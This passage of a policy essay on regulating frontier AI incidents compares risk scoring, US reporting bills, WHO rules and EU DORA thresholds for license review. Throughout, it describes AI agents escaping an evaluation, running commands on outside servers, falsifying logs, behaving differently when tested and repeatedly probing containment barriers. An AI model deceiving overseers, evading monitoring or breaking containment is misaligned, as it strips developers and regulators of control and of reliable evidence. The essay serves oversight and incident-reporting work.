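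Researchers have begun to build some of the necessary models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses fault trees and event trees to trace how a dangerous capability could lead to harm, and assigns a probability to each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) deals with criminals who use AI for hacking. Its main inputs can be put together roughly like this:

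*expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack*

The probability of success depends in turn on the separate steps of an attack. This kind of model forecasts harm over a year, while precursor analysis starts from a past event and estimates how close it came to causing harm. The two could share many branches. But no published work appears to score an actual AI incident as a precursor.

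The Hugging Face breach would be a natural first case to score, but the limits on the outside investigation excluded how well the safeguards worked and how far the compromise went, the two things a precursor analyst would most need to know. A license could fill this gap by requiring the developer to report, after every escape, which barriers were still working and how it knows.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) raises the more basic objection that fault trees and event trees assume a clear triggering event followed by component failures. Some accidents happen even though every part works as intended. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a method that looks for "unsafe control actions", meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context, whether or not anything has broken. The paper defines a near miss broadly,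 as an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have under different conditions.

OpenAI's decision to let the run continue after the June 27 alert illustrates this objection. The monitoring tool had worked, so a fault tree limited to broken equipment would miss the decision. But nuclear analysts include human error in their models, and an AI analyst could add a branch for staff who see an alert and do nothing, as in the invented example. The objection is a good reason to draw the trees more carefully and to use other methods to find missing branches, though it doesn't seem strong enough to rule out scoring.

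### Barriers that fail together, or come under attack

Multiplying the three barriers' failure rates makes sense only if each rate already accounts for whatever made the other barriers fail. That is difficult with software because, for example, an agent that obtained an administrator's password might be able to switch off the monitoring, open the files that hold its weights and lift the limit on outgoing data.

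Even a small chance that a single cause disables all three barriers outweighs everything else in the calculation. If this happens in 1% of escapes and the original figures otherwise hold, the score is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 100. That is a hundred times the original estimate, and improving any one barrier would hardly reduce it. Nuclear analysts can estimate from plant records how often one maintenance error affects several pumps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists statistical tools for quantities that vary together. These tools describe a dependence that has already been estimated, so they cannot make up for the lack of such records in AI.

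A capable model may also look for weak points in a barrier. Unlike a pump that fails to start, an agent can keep trying, and hundreds of copies can share what they learn. If the limit on outgoing data has a 1-in-50 chance of failing on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Assumption in the invented example | Score | Review at 1 in 1,000? |
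|---|---|---|
| The developer's own estimates | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Access controls ten times weaker | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| One cause disables all three barriers in 1% of escapes | About 1 in 100 | Yes |
| The model makes 100 attempts to get past the data limit | About 1 in 230 | Yes |

All four versions describe the same escape, but only three would open a review. The regulator would therefore need the probability that a barrier fails at some point during a whole incident, rather than its failure rate per attempt. That probability would have to be for a model with the same abilities as the one involved, and the regulator would need a new estimate for each major new model.

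The NRC leaves security-related event reports out of its precursor program and uses written criteria, not a risk score, to decide how to respond to security events. Under those criteria, an actual intrusion into a plant's protected area is enough for staff to consider sending the largest kind of team. An agent that deliberately works around its restrictions, even if only to pass a test, has more in common with an intruder than with a faulty valve, so a regulator would probably do better to judge such incidents by a plain rule than by a probability.

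### Estimating failure rates that nobody has measured

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the field's unsolved problems, because many safeguards lack a sustained record of use in practice. Developers can test a barrier, but it takes many tests to support a low failure rate. A developer would need 59 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a barrier fails less than once in 20 attempts, and 149 to be equally confident that it fails less than once in 50. These figures apply only if the tests resemble a real escape, which is hard to ensure when the model can detect that it is being tested.

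If there are too few tests, the regulator could ask experts for estimates, as analysts in other fields do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. After the summer of 2026, a panel might well overestimate the chance of another attack like the one on Hugging Face and give too little weight to, say, theft by an employee. A panel that the developer chose and paid might instead underestimate the risk.

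The same work recommends Bayesian methods, which start with the experts' opinion and revise it as evidence arrives. In the invented example, suppose the experts agree on a failure rate of 1 in 20 for the access controls, and the regulator gives their opinion as much weight as 20 tests with one failure. Testers then try to get past the controls ten times and succeed four times. The combined estimate is 5 failures in 30 tests, or 1 in 6, which raises the score for the escape from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

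An advantage of this procedure is that everyone can see how much the experts' opinion affects the result. However, the regulator cannot learn from it how much weight the opinion deserved. If the opinion had been given the weight of only two tests, the same ten attempts would have brought the estimate above 1 in 3.

### Rougher scores

A regulator that does not know the exact failure rates could also use ranges. Suppose the rates in the example lie between 0.05 and 0.2 for monitoring, 0.01 and 0.5 for the access controls, and 0.01 and 0.05 for the data limit. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 5 in a million, and multiplying the highest gives 5 in 1,000. The true value is unlikely to be at either end unless the developer was too optimistic or too pessimistic about all three barriers. But the highest result is a thousand times the lowest, and the threshold for a review lies between them.

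When a range straddles the threshold, it would be better to begin with an inspection, following the overlapping ranges in Management Directive 8.3, than to open a full license review immediately. The developer would then have a few weeks to narrow the range with new tests, and a review would open if the developer could not bring the upper end below the threshold. This puts the burden on the company that can do the tests. Opening a review whenever the upper end crosses the threshold would probably mean reviewing almost every escape, while using the lower end would mean reviewing almost none.

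*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors place likelihood and severity in bands, which similarly avoids false precision. A still simpler version would rate each remaining barrier as strong, moderate or weak. These ratings only rank the barriers. A weak barrier scored 3 does not necessarily fail three times as often as a strong one scored 1, so the regulator should not multiply or average the ratings. It could instead adopt a rule such as opening a review whenever no strong barrier was left.

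The simplest method is to count the independent barriers that remained. The International Nuclear Event Scale, which countries use to tell the public how serious an event was, does something like this for events without a radioactive release. A near accident at a nuclear power plant with no safety provisions remaining is rated level 3 of 7.

Counting barriers gives one that fails half the time the same weight as one that fails once in 50 attempts, so a developer could improve its count by adding several flimsy barriers. The regulator could reduce this problem by counting only barriers the developer has tested against the current model, and by treating barriers that one stolen password could disable as a single barrier.

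With those two conditions, it seems better to use a count to trigger a license review and a rough probability to decide how many inspectors to send. A wrong probability estimate might waste some inspectors' time or delay an inquiry, but it would not by itself put a company's license in question. A count is also much easier to make in the first days after an incident. On June 27, the agents controlled the package service, the run continued despite an alert, and no monitors were checking the models' reasoning. A regulator would have found it hard to name a tested barrier that was still in place in OpenAI's evaluation.

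## Should harm that has not yet occurred count?

A regulator can count the barriers that remained after an incident only if someone reports it. California's definition excludes most events that harmed nobody, while the US nuclear rules mostly cover such events. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would bring AI regulation closer to the nuclear approach through pre-harm triggers, which are rules that apply before anyone has shown harm.

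The main argument for counting harm that has not yet occurred is that disasters are too rare to learn from. If US nuclear operators had been required to report only core damage, the NRC would have received no reports from 2015 to 2024.

### Four kinds of pre-harm event

A pre-harm trigger might cover any of these:

- A lost safeguard. A protection stops working, whether or not anything takes advantage of it. For example, a software update switches off a developer's monitoring for a week, and no agent misbehaves in that time.
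- A near miss. Something goes wrong that could have caused serious harm, but a remaining safeguard or good luck prevents it.
- A dangerous capability found in testing. A developer learns that its new model can, say, guide a novice through making a pathogen. Nothing has gone wrong, and the test did its job.
- Deceptive behavior. A model hides its actions from its developer or falsifies the record of them, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

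These events raise different doubts about a license. A lost safeguard mostly raises doubts about the developer, while even an excellent developer will find dangerous capabilities if it builds powerful models. Deception by a model may undermine the evidence for the license. If the regulator relied on test results, and the model behaves well only when it detects a test, those results are much weaker evidence than they seemed.

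### Moran's bill: behaviors, capabilities and luck

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates its introduction to June 25, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The commerce secretary would decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of the following has occurred, and less time if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm:

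- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
- someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, or tries to steal them with a credible prospect of success, or a model tries to move weights out by itself;
- a model has capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, on a scale that could pose serious risks;
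- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, and the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for security or public safety;
- a near miss occurs, as the bill defines it.

The secretary could add other events by regulation.

The item on evading oversight is the broadest because it has no minimum level of seriousness. Its exception for testing is narrower than California's. A developer need not report behavior if it elicited that behavior solely through an evaluation designed to do so, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in production. The items on weapons and hacking capabilities have no exception for testing. One would make little sense, since developers usually find such capabilities through tests.

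The near-miss clause covers cases where one of the listed incidents or harms was "reasonably likely to occur", would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such circumstances are a third party's conduct, a user who lacked the ability or intent to do harm, and "other fortuity".

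Suppose a user tricks a model into giving complete, working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and the user is a curious student with no laboratory. The clause would probably require a report, because only the student's harmlessness prevented a disaster. If a filter had blocked the last essential step, the clause would not apply, even if every earlier filter had failed.

The clause reasonably leaves out events that a safeguard stopped, since filters on a popular model block dangerous requests all the time and a regulator would learn little from a report on each. But it treats an attempt stopped by the first of five safeguards the same as one stopped only by the last. A better version would also require a report when only one independent safeguard was left.

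The word "only" is also a problem because it excludes events in which luck and a safeguard both helped, and the developer is the first to judge what helped. The corroded lid at Davis-Besse would have been hard to classify because the steel lining that held back the water was there to resist corrosion, not to withstand the reactor's pressure by itself. A regulator could have attributed the outcome to luck even if the operator called the lining a safeguard.

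These limits matter less for misbehaving models, because the bill separately lists attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access, including failed ones. The bigger gap concerns lost safeguards. If monitoring was off for a week and no agent misbehaved, the developer could plausibly argue that no listed incident had been likely and that it therefore had nothing to report. A nuclear operator would normally have to report a comparable loss of a safeguard if no backup was working.

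### The FRONTIER Act: no injury needed

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Its definition is otherwise close to California's, which requires injury in both cases. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced this version with Lori Trahan and others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

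The bill's deception category keeps California's demanding condition that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsified records in OpenAI's test would therefore raise the same doubts under this bill as they do under SB 53, unless they formed part of a loss of control. The choice of definition also matters to the states, because the bill's preemption clause is meant to displace laws like SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, according to the sponsors' July summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

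Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report, counted from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The test in Moran's bill depends instead on what the developer itself knows or believes. On June 27, OpenAI let the run continue even though its responders had seen the agents' message board. Under Moran's bill, OpenAI might have replied that nobody there believed anything reportable had happened. That reply would not be enough under the FRONTIER Act if the facts OpenAI had learned supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If the agents' takeover of the service counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by June 30, eleven days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

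Both tests still favor a developer that doesn't look for incidents, such as one that runs an evaluation without its usual monitors, as OpenAI did. Trahan's November revisions address this by adding incidents the developer should have known about, and they also add near misses. Her office released a summary of the updated bill on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to the announcement Targeted News Service carried.

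"Should have known" is a useful addition, but a regulator would need a standard for what a reasonable developer notices, and when. A license could set that standard by stating which monitors must run during each test. If a required monitor would have caught the incident on Tuesday, the 72 hours would start on Tuesday, even if no one had switched it on.

The value of the near-miss provision depends on how the final text defines "near miss". If the text copied Moran's clause, it would leave out events that the last safeguard stopped. A definition closer to the OECD's "AI hazard", which covers anything that could plausibly lead to harm, would include far more events than a regulator could review.

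### Warner's bill: broad but voluntary

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, instead defines an AI safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" that operating an AI system will endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The event need not endanger anyone yet, so a week without monitoring could qualify. A separate definition covers security incidents, such as those that make a system easier to manipulate.

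The definitions do not mention near misses. Many would qualify anyway, but the wording fits some of them poorly, because a near miss may reveal an existing risk without increasing it. For example, if an agent escapes through a flaw that has existed for a year, the escape reveals a risk that the flaw had already created. SB 53's word "demonstrates" fits such cases better. Warner's bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish nonbinding examples of what "materially increases" means.

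Reporting under this system would be voluntary. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could submit confirmed or suspected incidents, and NIST would decide which to include in a public database. A broad definition does little damage in a voluntary system, since an unclear case leads at worst to an unnecessary entry. The same wording would be much riskier in a law that punished people for failing to report.

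The table shows how the three bills and California's law treat each kind of event when nobody has been harmed.

| Event | SB 53 | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | Secure A.I. Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost safeguard | No | Only if a listed incident was likely and luck prevented it | Only if it amounts to loss of control or exposes weights to unauthorized access | Yes, if it materially increases risk |
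| Near miss | No separate category | Yes, if only luck prevented it; many failed attempts also count | No separate category; added in November | Yes, if it materially increases risk |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | No | Yes, above a stated level | No | Unclear, since a capability is not obviously an event |
| Deceptive behavior | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, with a narrow exception for testing | Same as SB 53 | Yes, if it materially increases risk |
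| Usual deadline | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours | None |

### Diseases that countries must always report

Public health officials have faced the same choice between a fixed list and a general test. Until 2007, the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules required countries to report only a few named diseases, which by the end were cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, which appeared in southern China in late 2002, was not on the list, so the rules did not require China to report it.

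The International Health Regulations of 2005 replaced that system with a list and a test. A country must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, officials ask four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment.

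The four diseases are on the list because of what a single case, even a mild one, might lead to. In April 2024, the United States notified the WHO that a dairy worker in Texas had caught H5N1 bird flu, though the worker's only reported symptom was red eyes. The WHO did not declare an international emergency, which is a separate decision that its director-general makes after consulting an expert committee.

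An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, with a short list of events that developers must always report and a few questions for deciding which other events to report. The list might include a model's weights being copied outside the developer's control, an agent running code on an outside system without permission, and a model continuing to run after a command to stop.

The parallel is weaker for deception. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and server logs can often show whether an agent reached an outside machine, but no comparable test exists for whether a model meant to deceive its developer. An always-report list should therefore include only events that someone can check from records, such as an agent altering its own activity log. Developers and the regulator could use the questions for cases that require more judgment.

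### Would there be too many reports?

Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and in one of every 10,000 the model tries to get around some restriction. Under Moran's bill, that developer alone would have 100 reportable events a day. Most would probably be trivial, such as an agent trying a blocked web address a second time.

A new regulator might struggle with far fewer. The analysis *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill puts a new under secretary in charge of nearly everything but has no section setting up the office. An earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and included special authority to hire technical experts.

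A partial answer is to require less work for less serious events. The developer could keep a log of minor attempts and send the regulator monthly totals by type. It would send a short notice within 72 hours after an escape, a theft of weights or the failure of a named safeguard. It would send a full analysis of the cause only if the regulator asked for one or the event met a higher threshold. If the totals showed that attempts had risen from 100 a day to 1,000 after a new model came into use, the regulator would want to know why, even if every attempt had failed.

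This arrangement would give developers a reason to record serious events as minor ones, so inspectors would have to check samples of the logs. Developers would still report some unimportant events, but that is tolerable, since the NRC screens out most of the event reports it receives and still finds precursors among the rest.

### What is loss of control?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "loss of control" but doesn't define the term. It could mean that an agent left its sandbox, that it did something nobody had asked for, or that the developer tried to stop it and failed. An agent that deletes the wrong file fits the second description, but almost nobody would want a federal report about it. A developer that guessed wrong about what the term covers could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

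The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, made a similar complaint about another proposal for governing frontier AI, noting that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control. It also cited the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

That precedent shows the risk of leaving definitions for later, but it doesn't show that this one is impossible to write. A law could list observable facts: the agent acted on a system outside its authorized environment, continued after a stop command, changed its own permissions or monitoring, or left copies running that the developer could not locate. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas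 Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the bill. Containment would probably be easier to define than control, because a developer has to decide where an agent may go before starting the test.

Such a list would miss some cases. An agent could stay inside its permitted environment and quietly insert a flaw into the code it was writing, which many people would call a loss of control. The regulator would need the power to add events to the list as it learned of them, a power Moran's bill would give the commerce secretary.

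### Would it punish developers who test hard?

A developer that runs 500 difficult tests will find more dangerous capabilities and more deception than one that runs 50 easy ones. If every finding counted against its license, the careful developer would look worse, and its managers might reasonably decide to test less. A developer might also train its models to avoid the reportable behavior in monitored settings, which would reduce reports without making the models safer.

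Something similar happened in public health. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and their government reported it promptly. Within days, many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions punished the country for being good at detecting new variants.

Most of these texts address this problem with an exception for testing, which is too broad because some of the worst incidents of 2026 began in tests. The nuclear rule, which exempts only the planned effects of a test, would work better. If a developer asks a model to deceive a simulated supervisor and it does so, the deception is a planned effect and would be exempt. If the model also falsifies the real log of the test, the developer should report it.

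The license could also require a minimum amount of testing and let outside testers repeat some of it, so that a developer could not keep a clean record by avoiding hard tests. Warner's bill would do a version of this by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, so the government would not depend entirely on what a developer chose to look for.

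Even so, dangerous capabilities are a poor fit for a list of incidents. By late 2026, a regulator would expect a new frontier model to be able to materially help with hacking, yet under Moran's bill, developers might have to file an incident report for nearly every major model because of such capabilities. It would make more sense for developers to include these findings in the documents they submit before using or releasing a model, and for the regulator to treat them as unexpected events only if they exceed what it assumed when granting the license.

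### A report or a review?

Most events that have not yet caused harm should lead only to a report. The WHO's rules support this, since one case of a listed disease always requires a notification but does not by itself create an emergency. Moran's bill goes further and would generally bar governments from using the reports to regulate the developer, which would make the reports almost useless for license review.

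Some events contradict the grounds for a license before they cause any harm, and waiting for an injury would then make little sense. If a developer obtained its license by showing that its weights were secure, and a thief then copies all of them, that showing was wrong or is out of date. The developer cannot get the copy back, and the harm may come years later in another country, where nobody connects it to the theft. A complete theft of weights should therefore trigger a review automatically, even if the review finds that the developer took every reasonable precaution.

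A lost safeguard seems to justify a review if the license depended on it and no independent backup was working, or if the developer left it broken after learning of the fault. An hour's outage with a backup in place does not justify one. For a near miss, the regulator could base its decision on how many barriers remained, and also open a review if similar events kept happening. A newly found capability should lead to a review only if the license was granted on the assumption that the model lacked it and the existing safeguards were not designed for it.

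Deception is the hardest to judge because a small example may be the only visible sign of a larger problem. Still, reviewing a license over every small trial like those OpenAI's agents made would be excessive. The regulator could first check whether the same model had produced any of the test results in the license application. If it had, outside testers could repeat the most important tests under conditions the model was less likely to recognize. A large difference between the old and new results would be enough to open a review, because the regulator could no longer rely on the evidence it had used to grant the license.

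## Can several measures be combined into one test for a major incident?

A list of events that always count as major incidents works well for a stolen model, which is serious even if no one has been hurt. Many other incidents become more serious as they affect more people, last longer or keep happening. EU financial regulation handles these with a test that combines seven measures, and researchers have proposed a comparable test for AI.

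### How DORA classifies an incident

Since January 17, 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms in the EU to prepare for computer failures and attacks and to report the major ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" for 20 types of firm.

An incident can be major only if it affects critical services. These include systems that support an important function of the firm and financial services that need official authorization. A successful malicious intrusion into the firm's systems also counts. The incident must then normally meet at least two of six thresholds:

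| Measure | The threshold is met if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, are affected; more than 30% of the financial firms involved in the service are affected; more than 10% of normal daily transactions are affected, by number or value; or a client or firm of particular importance is affected |
| Reputation | The media report the incident; different clients complain repeatedly; the firm will probably break regulatory requirements; or it will probably lose clients, with a material effect on its business |
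| Duration | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a service supporting an important function is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | The incident has an impact in two or more EU member states |
| Data losses | Lost, altered, exposed or unavailable data harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses to the firm exceed, or will probably exceed, €100,000 |

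If someone maliciously gains unauthorized access and data losses may follow, the incident is major without meeting a second threshold, even if no customer has noticed anything. The regulation's preamble explains that the effects of an intrusion may not be known immediately.

Smaller incidents can also count together as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test. Firms must check for these every month. According to the preamble, such repetition can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risk. The smallest firms are exempt.

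*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines. A firm must send a short first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice, even if nothing has changed. The final report, with the root cause and the costs, is due a month after the latest version of the fuller report.

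### An invented bank outage

Suppose a bank that operates in one country has 2 million customers on its mobile app. In March, a faulty update locks 150,000 of them out for 90 minutes. In April, another locks out 90,000 for 50 minutes. The bank loses no data, few payments fail, and newspapers report neither outage. The app supports an important function, so both outages affect critical services.

| Measure | March | April | Both together |
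|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 150,000 (met) | 90,000 | Up to 240,000 (met) |
| Downtime | 90 minutes | 50 minutes | 140 minutes (met) |
| Cost to the bank | €60,000 | €55,000 | €115,000 (met) |
| Major incident? | No | No | Yes |

The bank does not have to report either outage when it happens. At its monthly check, it finds that both updates got through the same gap in its testing, so together they are a major incident. If it concludes this at 10 a.m., it must notify its supervisor by 2 p.m. The regulation does not explain how to add recurring incidents together, but here it doesn't matter whether the same customers were locked out twice.

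Classification under DORA depends on how many thresholds an incident crosses, not how far it crosses them. The March outage would have been major on its own if it had lasted another 31 minutes or if a newspaper had reported it, although a newspaper story would not have made the outage any worse for customers. If the update had instead locked out all 2 million customers and nothing else had changed, the outage would still have met only one threshold.

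### What the first years of reports showed

The Commission based DORA's test partly on guidelines that the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, issued in 2017 for payment services. These set a lower and a higher level for some measures. An incident was major if it reached the higher level on one measure or the lower level on three, so a very large outage could qualify on size alone. The EBA's *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2* were repealed on the day DORA took effect.

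The number of reports under those guidelines varied widely between countries, according to IR Global's *Improving major incident reporting for payment services*. On average, 38% of EU banks had reported an incident, but only 6% of payment and e-money institutions had. At least some of the others probably had incidents that they didn't report.

The EBA's *Consultation Paper on the revision of the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020) reviewed the reports from 2018 and 2019 and found that the test was too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. About 95% of the reports concerned operational failures, many of them temporary glitches with little effect, while some important security incidents fell below the thresholds. In about 16% of the reported incidents, the firm had downgraded the incident but never formally reclassified it as non-major. The EBA proposed raising the threshold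 for the value of affected transactions from €5 million to €15 million, which it expected to remove 30% of the reports triggered by that measure alone. It also proposed a new measure for breaches of security.

DORA's first year produced a similar pattern. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or about one for every five or six firms. The count excludes roughly 15% of the incidents firms notified, because their final reports had not arrived by early February 2026. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients. About half cost the firm less than €1,000, though some firms may have wrongly left out staff time.

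The report does not estimate how many incidents firms misclassified, but it mentions one firm whose unusual reading of the criteria noticeably raised its sector's total. The total also counts some failures many times. When a shared provider breaks down, each affected firm may have its own major incident, so one fault can produce dozens of reports.

The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms kept the damage small by detecting incidents early and containing them well. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks, attributes the low-impact reports to the test itself. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) calls the criteria "only loosely aligned with actual impact" and says its members meet the threshold for geographical spread almost automatically. AFME wants less reporting, and it misreads the annual average of 0.18 incidents per firm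 as a monthly one. But its point about geography is plausible, because a weekend outage of just over two hours at a bank with customers in several countries could meet two thresholds while hardly affecting anyone. The special rule on intrusions cannot explain most of the low-impact reports, because only 10% of the incidents concerned cybersecurity.

Including events with little impact is much less of a problem for a reporting threshold than for a review trigger. If every major incident under DORA had triggered a license review, supervisors would have started more than 3,000 reviews in 2025, many of them over events that affected almost nobody.

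### An eight-part test for AI

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew on DORA and other fields to build a test for AI incidents. It is meant to decide which incidents need an international response. In simplified form, an assessor works through these questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because the use was military?
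3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? Any of these leads to escalation even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them all as one.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
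6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The possible results are "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, and "discard". Gomez and colleagues applied the test to ten cases:

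- **Escalated (five):** state-sponsored hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; sexualized deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; and a network of websites that planted disinformation in AI training data.
- **Alerts (two):** an exposed database at the AI agent platform Moltbook, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
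- **Discarded (three):** an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The ricin case was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. That seems reasonable on the evidence, though a regulator should be able to reopen such a case if chat records turn up later.

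Excluding the school shooting is harder to accept. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but Gomez and colleagues treated the model as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as a cause of the attack. This may be right for deciding whether other countries need to respond. It would be wrong for a license review because, if the allegation is true, a safeguard flagged the danger and the company did not act. A test for license review should therefore check whether a safeguard failed before checking whether the model caused the harm.

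Two of the escalations are also less well supported than they appear. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the test has no way to combine categories. Gomez and colleagues still escalated both for severity, after using question 4 to group the many small harms and assess them together. But if the combined harm did not reach level 4 in any category, a strict reading of their rules would not justify escalating either case for severity.

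The exercise has other limits. The team that wrote the test also made all the assessments, and it acknowledges that others might have judged some cases differently. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Most were already well known, so the exercise shows little about how often the test would wrongly flag one of the thousands of ordinary faults that never make the news. It does show fairly clearly where such a test is likely to have trouble.

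### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four causes of missed incidents. One is that many rules apply only after harm is confirmed, but developers often cannot see the harm because it happens outside their systems.

Some legal thresholds are also hard to apply. Before a developer can tell whether its model has infringed the EU's fundamental-rights obligations, someone has to list those obligations and work out what an infringement would look like in the developer's data. Exact numbers are easier to apply but can exclude a lot of harm that falls below them. In the paper's example, a cyber breach causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, yet falls below SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

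The remaining two causes are a lack of aggregation and the treatment of continuing harm as a single event.

The Grok case shows why related harms need to be assessed together. At the peak, according to Gomez and colleagues, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A whole day at that rate would produce about 160,000. Thousands of unconnected users were making the images, and a single image might score level 2 or 3. A regulator that assessed one image at a time might never find that the threshold had been met, although all the images depended on the same product feature.

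Deciding what counts as the same cause is difficult. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025) asks the EU to drop the rule on recurring incidents, partly because a label such as "change management" can cover a weak control, a problem with one service or an employee's mistake. An AI regulator would face the same problem with "jailbreak" or "misalignment", which could group hundreds of unrelated events. A better test would be whether one specific repair would have prevented all the incidents. The lack of an adequate filter on an image feature would then count as a single cause, but a description as broad as "users found ways around the rules" would not.

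That is a reason to define causes more carefully while keeping aggregation. For license review, the recurring-incident rule may be the most useful part of DORA, because a second failure from the same cause suggests that the developer did not find or fix the problem the first time. DORA's six-month window would need reconsidering, since a developer may replace its main model within that time. The regulator could track incidents by cause instead of by model, so that a flaw in the testing environment still counted after the developer moved to a new version.

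### Harm without a beginning or an end

Aggregation works less well when there are no separate incidents to add up. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These figures do not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Even if it caused only a small part of that distress, the harm would have no start date and no point at which the company could report it resolved.

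The paper calls this a standing condition. Such harm affects many countries every week, so a test based on size and geography would either be triggered permanently or have to exclude it, and neither would help a regulator decide when to act.

The proposed solution is to monitor harm for "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution". Banks similarly compare fraud losses with a normal level and investigate if the losses rise too far. For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on categories of harm, measuring them continuously, and then setting the levels that require a report. The categories come first because developers currently measure different things. OpenAI counted signs of mental distress, while Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for what it calls "disempowerment potential". Anthropic found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, but the share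 rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

Random variation would be a fairly small problem for a popular product. In a random sample of one million users, a rate of 0.07% gives about 700 cases, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 50. A jump to 900 after a new model came into use would therefore need another explanation, which might be the model, a distressing event in the news, or a change in the software that detects the signs. The developer could at least check the last of these by running the old and new software on the same conversations.

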